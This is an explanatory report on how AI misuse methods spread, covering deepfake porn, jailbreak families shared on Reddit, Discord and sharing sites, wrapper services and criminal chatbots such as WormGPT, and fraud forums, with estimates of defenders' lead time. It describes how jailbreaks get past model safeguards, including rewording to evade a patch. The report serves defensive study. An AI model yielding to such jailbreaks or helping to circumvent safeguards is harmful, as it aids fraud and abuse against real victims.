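# How new AI misuse methods spread, and whether watching early users gives defenders time

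## How a new misuse method becomes common

People misuse AI systems to commit fraud, to make sexual images of others without their consent, and to get help that the developers meant the systems to withhold. Many of them copy someone else's method from a forum post or a ready-made tool, so there is often a period when only a handful of people know a method. Defenders would like to use that period to prepare.

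Face-swapped celebrity pornography spread from one Reddit user to a large forum in the winter of 2017–18. In late 2017, a user called "deepfakes" posted videos in which he had put celebrities' faces onto porn performers' bodies. He had developed his face-swapping algorithm with open-source software, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. Fans set up a dedicated Reddit forum, and by mid-January 2018 users had FakeApp, an easy-to-use application that ran the algorithm for them, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. The forum had nearly 90,000 subscribers when Reddit shut it down, Vice reported.

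The face swap was a misuse method, meaning a repeatable way of using an AI system to cause harm, which one person can pass to another. The user "deepfakes" was its pioneer, one of the few people who first make a method work. Pioneers may be researchers, hobbyists or criminals. The Reddit forum was an early community, where pioneers post and refine methods before most abusers know of them. Chat channels and sharing sites can also be early communities. FakeApp was packaging, meaning a tool, template or service that lets people without special skill use a method that used to require it. Mainstream abuse begins when people who didn't help develop the method, and who need no special skill, use it at a level the investigator has set in advance. For face swaps, that level might be a thousand new videos a month or ten police complaints, and each would give a different start date.

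A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. The provider, the company that runs the model, can respond by changing the safeguards or closing accounts. These responses don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it privately, and the maker cannot patch or monitor those copies. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums, dated January to July 2025. Some forum members praised open models for their loose restrictions and privacy. Others thought these models were too weak for serious work, which helps to explain why so much effort still went into jailbreaking commercial ones.

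### Who takes up a method, and why

The standard account of how new things spread comes from *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American rural sociologist Everett Rogers. Much of the early research behind it was on farmers. Iowa growers, for example, took more than ten years to switch to hybrid seed corn, and most at first planted it on only part of their land. Rogers argued that people adopt an innovation largely because others around them have, and he sorted adopters into five groups by how early they act.

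| Group | Share of all eventual adopters | Running total | When they adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average date |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Between two and one standard deviations before it |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | From one standard deviation before it up to the average |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Up to one standard deviation after it |
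| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Later still |

Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990) explain in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models* where the percentages in the last column come from. Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and cut the curve at its standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, so every innovation has 2.5 per cent innovators by definition. Mahajan and his co-authors object that many products do not follow a bell curve, and that Rogers gave no empirical or analytical reason why each group should be the same size for every product. The shares are therefore conventions, not findings about criminals. Dupont and colleagues, who apply the theory to cybercrime, call them indicative only.

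Innovators tolerate uncertainty and will try almost anything. Early adopters are choosier, and their peers respect their judgement, so the majority tends to wait for them. If offenders behave in the same way, an innovator's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a method will catch on, and a favourable verdict from a respected forum member is stronger evidence. In some of the verdicts that Dupont and colleagues collected, experienced members dismissed several criminal chatbots as scams, or as jailbroken commercial models under a new name.

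Rogers also named five attributes of an innovation, as potential users perceive them, that affect how quickly it is adopted. Four speed adoption: relative advantage over what users already do, compatibility with their needs and values, trialability (the chance to experiment before committing), and observability (the chance to see it work for somebody else). The fifth, complexity, slows adoption. A jailbreak that a novice can paste into a free chatbot has high trialability. Packaging a method mainly reduces its complexity. Defenders can use the same five attributes to assess any method that has just surfaced.

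Rogers wrote for people who wanted good ideas to spread faster, so he had no reason to consider much of the friction that exists among criminals. Dupont and colleagues propose the name "change retardants" for the things that hold adoption back: fear of arrest, rumours, contradictory information and publicity for failures. Observability also carries a risk for offenders, because a provider or the police may notice a method that other offenders can see working.

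Users also change what they adopt, which Rogers called re-invention. In the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied, members discussed using general-purpose chatbots to rehearse confidence tricks, suggest lines to scam call-centre workers and negotiate with ransomware victims. Re-invention goes with faster and wider adoption, because people can adapt a method to their own purposes. It also makes users harder to count, because someone who searches for one exact jailbreak text will find it less often as users rewrite it, even while the underlying method spreads.

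### The S-curve

The running total of adopters, drawn against time, makes an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. A common formula for it is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the method by time t, t0 is the time when half of them have, and k is the growth rate. While F is small, the number of users multiplies by about e^k in each unit of time. If k is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) per month, the number of users at first doubles every month. The logistic curve differs slightly from the one behind Rogers's table, but his cut-offs still work as milestones.

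The time from a share a to a larger share b follows by rearranging the formula:

time = [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]/k

Growth from 2.5 to 16 per cent, where Rogers's early-adopter category ends, therefore takes (−1.658 + 3.664)/0.693, or about 2.9 months. Growth from 2.5 to 50 per cent takes 3.664/0.693, or about 5.3 months. Uninterrupted doubling would reach 50 per cent in 4.3 months, but the curve takes longer because fewer people are left to adopt the method. If users double every week instead of every month, the same increases take 2.9 and 5.3 weeks, which leaves a defender much less time.

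All of this assumes a known eventual number of users, which nobody has while a method is still spreading. Suppose a watcher counts 25 users, doubling monthly. If the method will end with 1,000 users, those 25 are 2.5 per cent of the total and the halfway point is 5.3 months away. If it will end with 100,000, they are 0.025 per cent and the halfway point, 50,000 users, is twelve months away. The current growth rates in the two cases are within 3 per cent of each other, and no count of forum posts is precise enough to tell them apart. So a watcher can measure early growth and still have little idea whether the method will reach a thousand users or a hundred thousand. The total can also rise when someone packages the method, or fall when a provider blocks it. Dupont and colleagues think it is too early to predict how steep or flat the adoption curve will be for cybercrime as a whole.

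### Lead time and usable lead time

A signal is a dated observation in an early community that a method exists or is gaining users. Lead time is the gap between the first signal that a watcher could have seen and the start of mainstream abuse:

L = t(mainstream) − t(signal)

The measured lead time depends on the threshold chosen for "mainstream". On the monthly-doubling curve above, with the first signal at 2.5 per cent, the lead time is 2.9 months for a threshold of 16 per cent and 5.3 months for a threshold of 50 per cent. Each study has to fix the threshold beforehand, because someone who chose it after the event could nearly double the apparent warning without having noticed anything sooner.

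Lead time is also more generous than what a defender actually gets. Somebody has to notice the signal among thousands of other posts and check that the method works. Then somebody has to build a defence and put it into service. Usable lead time subtracts both:

U = L − time to notice and check − time to put a defence in place

In an invented case, the first post about a method appears on 1 March and mainstream abuse begins on 30 April, so L is 60 days. The watchers need 25 days to notice the post and confirm that the method works, so they finish on 26 March. The provider then needs 45 days to change its safeguards, so the change goes live on 10 May. U is 60 − 25 − 45, or −10 days. The watchers were right about the method five weeks before mainstream abuse began, but the new safeguards still came ten days late. If the watchers had needed only 10 days to notice the post and confirm the method,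 U would have been +5 days.

A late defence may still prevent much of the harm that would have followed. But a negative U means the defence was not in place before the abuse became common, despite the warning, and the watch's funders won't see this if they are told only L.

### Talk, use and harm

"Spread" can mean that more people discuss a method, that more people use it, or that it does more damage. Any of these can increase without the others, and communities of early users mostly provide evidence of discussion.

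*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found a wide gap between talk and use on cybercrime forums. Its data were 97,895 AI-related threads, started between November 2022 and December 2025, from a research archive of cybercrime forums and chat channels. "Dark AI" services, which sellers generally advertised as chatbots without safeguards, attracted long speculative discussions and many requests for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence of users describing success with them. A count of mentions of these products would have measured advertising and curiosity. The data stop a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since, so the finding may not hold for today's tools. Talk can also understate use, because offenders may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, as Dupont and colleagues point out. They also note that some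 of the posters are undercover analysts.

Providers can see use in their own logs, but they publish only a selection of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had identified, and states that they are not typical misuse. Such reports are good evidence of what early users can do with a method, but they don't reliably indicate how many people are using it.

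Fake expense receipts show that use of a new method can grow faster than the harm it causes. AppZen, a company that sells software for checking expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, a rise that looks like the steep part of an S-curve. But the 1,471 receipts behind that figure totalled only $148,143, about $100 each, and AppZen's own co-founder says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts. Before AI, people faked receipts with templates. If the same people have merely changed tools, the AI share of fraudulent receipts can go from nothing to most of the total with little change in the money lost.

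The "AI homeless man" prank of October 2025 drew far more attention than recorded harm. Pranksters sent relatives a generated picture of a stranger in their home. Image tools made the picture from a one-line request, and a video-editing app offered a template. One TikTok video of the prank received 5.5 million likes and copies spread to other apps, Vice reported. Police in Round Rock, Texas, traced two emergency calls to the prank, according to Police1. Nobody could have worked out the number of calls from the number of likes. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) still classes the episode as an incident, because false calls waste emergency resources and can endanger officers.

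### Two rival explanations

A method can become common in at least two ways besides people copying its first users. In both, watching an early community may give defenders little or no warning.

A misuse method can become common through independent reinvention, where many people think of an obvious method separately instead of learning it from each other's posts. (Rogers uses "re-invention" to mean modifying something one has adopted.) The fake receipts may be an example. Those in AppZen's figures came from 745 employees at 174 companies, and someone who already has an image generator and an expense form probably doesn't need a forum to think of using them together. But the figures don't show how those employees learned the method, and they could also have heard about it from colleagues.

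A method can also become common when a product release makes it available to everyone at once. The rise in AI-generated receipts fits better with the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in late March 2025 than with the model's launch in 2024. The accountancy body ICAEW (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that the rise coincided with the launch, but AppZen found no AI receipts in 2024.

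A model by Frank Bass, which Mahajan and colleagues set beside Rogers's, puts copying and these rivals into one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient q measures imitation, whose effect grows with F, the share who have already adopted. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as mass media, which acts on people regardless of how many have adopted. The equation gives the logistic curve, with its slow start, when p is zero, but growth is fastest on the first day when q is zero. Most real cases involve both kinds of influence. For the 11 household products that Bass studied, q was between 9 and 86 times p. By the formula in Mahajan and colleagues' paper, outside influence accounts for roughly 26 per cent of adoptions at the lowest of these ratios and 5 per cent at the highest. Early warning depends on q, because when p dominates there is barely any early stage to observe.

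The shape of the curve cannot distinguish separate discovery from a product release, because both act through p, but other evidence can help. Copied methods tend to keep the same wording or template from user to user, while separate discoveries should vary more. A product release has a date that can be compared with when use rose.

The surge in sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had such a date. In late December 2025, X let any user ask Grok to alter photos already on the platform (LexisNexis, *How Grok pushed deepfake “nudification” mainstream*, 2026). In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 Grok images of all kinds in the nine days before 31 December, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared two such images. They counted more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, and conservatively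 estimated that 1.8 million of those were sexualised images of women. Hughes and colleagues use the case to distinguish harms that require specialist adaptation from harms that a product makes possible "out of the box".

Copying contributed even here, because Grok posted its results in public, where anyone could see them and try the same request. The Indian news site The Quint searched X and found early signals too: a first successful request on 17 December, more on the 27th, and hundreds by the 30th. Someone who noticed that first request would have had 14 days before the surge. X first restricted image requests on day 22, counting from the same request.

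## Tracing jailbreaks from hobbyist posts to paid services

Jailbreaks are easier to trace than most misuse methods, because a jailbreak is usually text that people post online and copy from one another. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts (the texts that users give a model) shared between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the messaging platform Discord (chat groups that people join by invitation), three websites for sharing prompts, and two existing datasets. The study counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way. Three people who labelled a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. Providers have since replaced the models involved, so the figures are historical, but they help date the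 early steps in how jailbreaks spread.

### From a first post to the sharing sites

Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks to find copies. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, converted the count into a similarity score, and linked pairs that scored above 0.5. A standard algorithm then found 131 groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. The researchers call these groups "communities", but "families" is clearer because they contain similar texts, not people. Shared wording suggests that users copied one another rather than coming up with the same idea independently. The method misses people who reworded a borrowed idea, so it probably understates how far ideas spread.

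The most widespread jailbreak family began with a post on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants started to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord on 9 February. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine variants, and on average two accounts shared each of these, on two of the 14 sources, over 42 days. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Someone who raised the alarm over every new family in 2023, expecting it to grow to nine variants, would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

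Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread the jailbreaks that work, and their tests partly support this. They had GPT-4 generate 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibit, checked the questions by hand, and put them to six models with a jailbreak attached. GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered 68.5 per cent of the questions on average when the jailbreak came from one of the 11 large families, and 64.4 per cent when it came from a smaller one. Jailbreaks that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time were more common in the large families (15 of the 55 tested) than in the rest (16 of 129), but a defender who watched only the large families would have missed those 16.

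These averages also overstate the jailbreaks' effect on some subjects, because GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of the questions without a jailbreak. It freely gave legal and financial advice, despite rules against it. But on questions about fraud, the jailbreaks raised the share it answered from 0.7 to 63.2 per cent.

Few people refined the jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each, for a total of about 250, or 18 per cent of the collection. The user of the most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, argued about technique with other members, and soon adapted the jailbreaks to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. One person can hold several accounts, so the 28 may belong to fewer people.

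Jailbreaks usually reached the sharing websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. This gap is the study's closest measure of lead time, although a jailbreak's arrival on a sharing site comes before mainstream abuse and doesn't guarantee it. In the invented example in the previous section, watchers took 25 days to notice a post and confirm that the method worked, which is longer than the average gap.

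Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62 and 100 per cent of each month's jailbreaks. From September, the websites supplied more than 75 per cent, and two of the newest large families appeared only on one sharing site. Part of this shift may come from the choice of sources, since three of the six Discord servers yielded no prompts after September. Even so, someone who had learned in the spring to watch Reddit would have needed to watch the websites by the autumn.

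Some users also tried to keep their jailbreaks from spreading. One large family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Members had asked each other not to post it on public platforms, so that it would escape detection. Only someone watching from inside that Discord server would have had months of warning.

### Wrapper services and criminal chatbots

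On the sharing sites, Shen and colleagues saw users bundle a jailbreak with a model so that visitors could use the two together without copying anything. A wrapper service does the same for money, reselling access to an existing model with a jailbreak built in. The customer types a request into the seller's page, and the seller's software adds the jailbreak, sends both to the provider's model and returns the answer. The customer needs no skill and never sees the jailbreak. If the provider blocks it, the seller can substitute another without telling anyone.

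*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) examined 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dated from November 2022 to October 2023. Of these, 25 advertised malicious chatbots, covering 14 different services. On two public hosting sites, where people can combine a model with their own instructions, the study found another 198 applications that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. These 212 services and applications used eight underlying models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

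Few of the 212 were wrapper services in the strict sense. The 198 applications were open to the public and not sold on criminal markets. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services and classed three of those as running on jailbreaks. Five ran on "uncensored" models, which have no safeguards to bypass, and one used an ordinary model with its safeguards in place.

Packaging soon followed the first posts. The earliest malicious application on one of the hosting sites dates from 27 February 2023, 50 days after the first post in Shen and colleagues' most widespread jailbreak family. The earliest sales listing that Lin and colleagues found dates from 12 April, 94 days after that post. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum advertisement from the first quarter of 2023 for a criminal chatbot, so sales began earlier than Lin's sample suggests. Nobody has shown that the sellers used jailbreaks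 from that family, so these intervals only indicate how soon packaging followed jailbreaking in general.

In July and August 2023, the number of sales listings rose from two to 12. The rise resembles the steep part of an S-curve but may reflect one person's marketing, because a single seller was behind 11 of the 25 listings in the whole study. Listings also outlast the products. In March 2024, all but one of the listings were still up, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on, and two because their hosting sites had closed.

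The applications on the public hosting sites lasted longer. Lin and colleagues reported them to the two sites in autumn 2023, and 150 of the 198 were still available the following March. On the one site that publishes usage figures, the malicious applications averaged 10,603 uses each, against 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. The site's 73 malicious applications had about 774,000 uses in total, which suggests an audience well beyond the people who wrote the jailbreaks. This is only weak evidence of mainstream abuse, because the researchers classed an application as malicious if it would answer a malicious request, and the usage counts don't show what users asked for.

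Defenders could not have found these products by searching for a known jailbreak. Lin and colleagues recovered 182 different jailbreak texts from about 200 products, nearly one each, and had to reconstruct 52 of them because the owners hid the wording.

WormGPT was the best known of the commercial services and made headlines around the world. Its seller advertised it in July 2023 at about €109 a month. Other services charged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month, less than the $399 that one seller of conventional malware was asking. Lin and colleagues traced two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses, which received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September. The money came in 84 payments, so at most 84 buyers used those addresses. Some may have received nothing, since the researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services and never got access, and people on underground forums reported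 the same problem. WormGPT's seller then announced that it was closing and blamed media pressure.

Imitators kept appearing, and by 2025 forum members were discussing 27 criminal AI products, though Dupont and colleagues found that 21 of these came up only once or twice.

Hughes and colleagues trace interest in such products after WormGPT. Software sorted their 97,895 AI-related threads into 122 topics, and two researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely: 300 drawn at random, another 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked out because they seemed to be about using AI to write code. The coding threads were longer and looked more relevant than the rest, but the researchers warn that they would have been wholly misleading on their own. They made up less than 3 per cent of the total and left out the kinds of AI use that were more common on the forums. Anyone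 who uses a language model to filter forum posts needs a random sample to check it against.

Sellers kept advertising new criminal chatbots on most major forums until late 2024, but discussion of them had been falling since early that year. Even at its peak, WormGPT featured in fewer than 25 threads at a time. In the second quarter of 2024, self-described developers of one widely reported criminal chatbot told a forum that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. They wrote that anybody could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

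A fall in discussion does not by itself show that a product has failed. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar decline in threads about mass-producing web articles with AI, but read it as a sign of success, reasoning that people had worked out what to do and no longer needed to ask. Users of the article tools had traded strategies and reported results, whereas the reports that did appear in threads about criminal chatbots were mostly complaints that the tools could not produce working code without expert help.

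### Patching and replacement

Many of the 2023 jailbreaks kept working for months. Shen and colleagues identified five that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the oldest of which had been online for more than 240 days. A post can stay online after its jailbreak stops working, but the researchers also tested jailbreaks on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The jailbreaks did almost as well on the June version as on the March one, but most failed on the November version.

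| Share of forbidden questions that GPT-3.5 answered | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Large families, average jailbreak | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Large families, best jailbreak | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Smaller families, average jailbreak | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Smaller families, best jailbreak | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

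With the November version, adding a typical jailbreak to a question made an answer less likely. The model refused to add one and one when the request included a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak regardless of the question. This explains why the patch worked so well against known jailbreaks and why rewording them could get around it. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent, and it usually took fewer than ten attempts to find a version that did better than the original. Three obscure jailbreaks from the smaller families also still worked more than 80 per cent of the time, and two of those came from Discord.

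Users had been adapting their jailbreaks all year. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. They were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released versions with stronger safeguards. But Shen and colleagues found only a weak link between length and success, and it could have been due to chance.

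Replacements also come from outside the hobbyist and criminal worlds. In July 2025 a member of a criminal forum shared an academic paper on a new way to jailbreak models, within about a month of its publication. This fits a finding that Hughes and colleagues report from earlier cybercrime research, that new techniques mostly come from academics, security companies and governments, and seldom from the underground. Researchers are therefore often the pioneers of a jailbreak, and their paper may be the first sign of it.

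By 2025, community jailbreaks were meeting much stronger resistance. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks Reddit, Discord, X, the code-sharing site GitHub and some security forums every hour. A first filter searches for 127 relevant terms, and a language model then judges the remaining posts. They say the system takes in about 2.1 million posts a day, which the first filter cuts to 43,000. Their published analysis started with only 352 candidates from January to May 2025, and removing unreadable files and duplicates left 198 distinct prompts. Discord supplied 43 per cent of the 198, Reddit 31, GitHub 18 and the security forums 8, while none came from X.

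The researchers rewrote each of the 198 prompts in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2.0 per cent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9 per cent drew partial or ambiguous answers, so the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks mostly as users had written them and used a fixed set of questions.

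A low average can also mislead, since an abuser needs only one attempt to work. If every attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance, someone who tried all 71 versions of a prompt would have a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^71) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse similar ones, so the true figure is probably lower, though it would still be well above 2 per cent.

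Gasmi and colleagues also gave each prompt a risk score, based on the harm it could do, its sophistication and how much attention it had drawn online. Prompts with moderate scores succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time and those with low scores 11.3 per cent. That order is as expected, but both rates are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2.0 per cent. The system is designed to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would show how long jailbreaks last. The published study covers only one point in time, so it provides no evidence on how long they last or whether watching these platforms gives any warning.

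In the forum threads that Hughes and colleagues read, early success with jailbreaks gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Forum members reported that working jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week, though nobody timed them. These jailbreaks had been posted where a provider's staff could read them. One that a small group keeps to itself, as the Discord members tried to do in 2023, may last much longer.

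How long a jailbreak keeps working also depends on how soon the provider learns of it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, as of August 2026 outsiders who found a jailbreak often had no way to report it to the developer, and most existing reporting schemes required overly broad confidentiality agreements.

When jailbreaks for commercial chatbots stopped lasting, forum members turned to open-weight models. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working indefinitely, so members began sharing established ones. In 2025, open-weight models needed expensive hardware, ran slowly and gave worse answers than the commercial ones, but these drawbacks shrink as the models improve.

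### How much safeguards slow people down

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have an effect even when people can get round them. A jailbreak that stops working within days is a serious obstacle for someone trying to build a business on it, though only a nuisance for someone who wants to ask a few questions. The move to weaker models supports this view, since few people would accept worse answers if the better chatbots were still easy to jailbreak.

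Expert testing supports this. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers could still jailbreak every leading model, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The protection is uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

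These figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, and the forum reports describe how long one lasts. Together they give a rough idea of how much work it takes to maintain access. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find and works for a week, constant access takes nearly one working day in every five. Few hobbyists would keep that up. A wrapper service with 100 subscribers could do the same work for all of them, which comes to about four minutes per subscriber each week. Stronger safeguards might therefore drive casual abusers towards paid services without stopping them. Hughes and colleagues saw no sign of this on the forums by the end of 2025, when interest in criminal chatbots had been declining for well over a year. They suggest that the prices of services that depend on jailbreaks could measure how well safeguards are holding. Those prices would also show whether casual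 abusers had begun moving to paid services.

Safeguards are only one reason novices got little out of AI, which weakens the case that safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners already had ready-made scripts to copy, and that skilled members mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, which a chatbot gives without a jailbreak. Some of the low uptake would therefore have happened without safeguards.

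The study also covered only forums open to anyone. It left out invitation-only groups, and some of the trade may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. People with a working method also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that on these forums a successful method normally creates a secondary market in tools, guides and support, and they found hardly any. That is a good answer for methods people make money by selling, but it is less convincing for a fraud gang that profits from using a method and would gain nothing by advertising it.

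The data also stop in December 2025. Because today's models are more capable, a jailbreak that works for only three days may do more damage than a permanent one could in 2024. There is good evidence that safeguards on the main commercial chatbots held back casual abusers up to the end of 2025, but we can infer little from it about organised groups or about what has happened since.

### Where jailbreaks circulated in 2026

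Reports from 2026 describe a jailbreak trade that has spread across several platforms. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence company Open Measures, said that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He said they also promote them on X, but called that part more an interpretation than a finding from data. People were already refining jailbreaks on Discord in 2023. If his description is right, someone who watches only Telegram will usually see a jailbreak after others have finished refining it.

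Threat-intelligence companies have a commercial interest in what they report about this trade, because they sell protection against it. Bitsight's researchers found jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in private messages and in marketplace-style conversations between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that some users had moved from fixed texts to disguising their requests or routing them between different models. Comparing texts, as Shen and colleagues did, would pick up less of this activity, because these users no longer copy the same wording.

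Interest in a new model now begins almost at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the next day a Russian-speaking member of a criminal forum was telling others about it, according to the *Flash Report* from the security company ZeroFox. ZeroFox also found people on Telegram offering what it calls alleged jailbreaks for earlier Claude models. Lin and colleagues paid for three services in 2023 and received none of them, so defenders should confirm that an offer is genuine before treating it as evidence of a working method.

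## Tracing fraud methods through forums and marketplaces

Unlike a jailbreak, which is useful to anyone who copies it, a new fraud technique rarely makes money by itself. Someone who learns to fool a bank's identity check with a generated face can open an account in another person's name, but to profit they also need stolen money to pass through the account and a way to get that money out. Most fraudsters can't do all of this well, so they buy what they lack from specialists.

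The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes fraud groups in Southeast Asia that no longer have to launder money, write malware or steal personal data themselves, because they can buy laundering services, malware and stolen data on underground markets. McPherson reports for Reuters that Delphine Schantz of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) likens the arrangement to corporate franchising. Specialised departments launder money, traffic people or harvest data, and all of them connect to one network of services.

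The people who first discuss a technique are therefore often not the people who take money from victims. The technique has to reach the second group through a sale, a tutorial or someone who belongs to both groups, and it may never do so if it doesn't solve a problem the second group has. A defender who notices it while it is spreading may gain some time. Defenders don't get this chance when one person carries out the whole fraud, as when an employee generates a fake expense receipt with AI, submits it and collects the money.

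### Six stages on one forum

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied this division of labour on Dread, an English-language discussion forum that opened in 2018. Dread works much like Reddit but runs on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The researchers started from a large fraud community and listed the 20 other communities that its members mentioned most often. They kept eight of those, dropping communities that serve the whole forum, the customer-support channels of particular marketplaces, and any community with fewer than 100 posts.

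In the resulting nine communities, 50,761 accounts wrote 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments between February 2018 and January 2026. The researchers read each community's stated purpose and a sample of its busiest threads, then assigned the community to one of six stages in a fraud.

| Stage | What members discuss | Communities | Accounts | Posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and technical infrastructure | 1 | 15,025 | 65,332 |
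| Data acquisition | Stolen card details and personal data | 2 | 19,720 | 102,059 |
| Technique | Fraud methods, including refund fraud | 2 | 25,638 | 171,290 |
| Identity | Forged documents and ways round identity checks | 2 | 5,426 | 16,645 |
| Execution | Attacks on banks and their defences | 1 | 2,065 | 6,467 |
| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 1 | 3,478 | 11,231 |

The researchers acknowledge that real schemes can skip some of the six stages or go through them in a different order. The first three stages in the table, in which fraudsters prepare for a fraud, account for 90.8 per cent of everything members wrote, and the other 9.2 per cent concerns forging identities, attacking banks and laundering the proceeds.

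The stages cover some kinds of fraud much better than others. The execution stage has only one community, which is about banks, and none of the nine communities specialises in romance or investment scams, in which the fraudster wins a victim's trust over weeks or months. A new way of deceiving people in conversation could spread widely without leaving much trace in this data.

### Who crosses from one stage to another

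Most accounts (71.6 per cent) posted in only one stage, and only 8.8 per cent posted in three or more. Sundriyal and colleagues call this last group, 4,468 accounts, "bridgers". Bridgers wrote 48.4 per cent of all posts and comments. The typical bridger wrote 15 times over 206 days, while the typical other account wrote twice and was active for less than a day.

Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because an account has to post at least three times to appear in three stages, and accounts that post more have more chances to reach all three. The study counts accounts rather than people, so a fraudster who changes accounts every few months for safety would look like several short-lived specialists. Someone who reads every community but posts in only one would also look like a specialist.

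A third of the bridgers posted only in the three preparatory stages. Half posted in some of the preparatory stages and one later stage, and 15 per cent posted in two later stages. Another 89 accounts posted in all three later stages and at least one preparatory stage. The researchers call these accounts "full-chain operators", although an account can qualify without posting in all six stages. The 89 accounts wrote 6.8 per cent of the content, and half were active for more than two years.

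To test whether particular stages shared more users than chance would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned each account's communities while keeping the number of communities per account fixed. They repeated this 500 times and averaged the overlap between each pair of stages. Data acquisition and technique shared 9,226 accounts, 3.2 times the 2,892 expected by chance. Execution and extraction shared only 259, compared with 892 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the preparatory stages form one close-knit group and that the later stages consist of separate specialists.

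The chance figures are doubtful, however, because they don't adjust for how popular each community is. The figure is 892 both for execution and extraction and for execution and capability, even though capability has more than four times as many accounts as extraction. Small stages will therefore look isolated just because they have few accounts.

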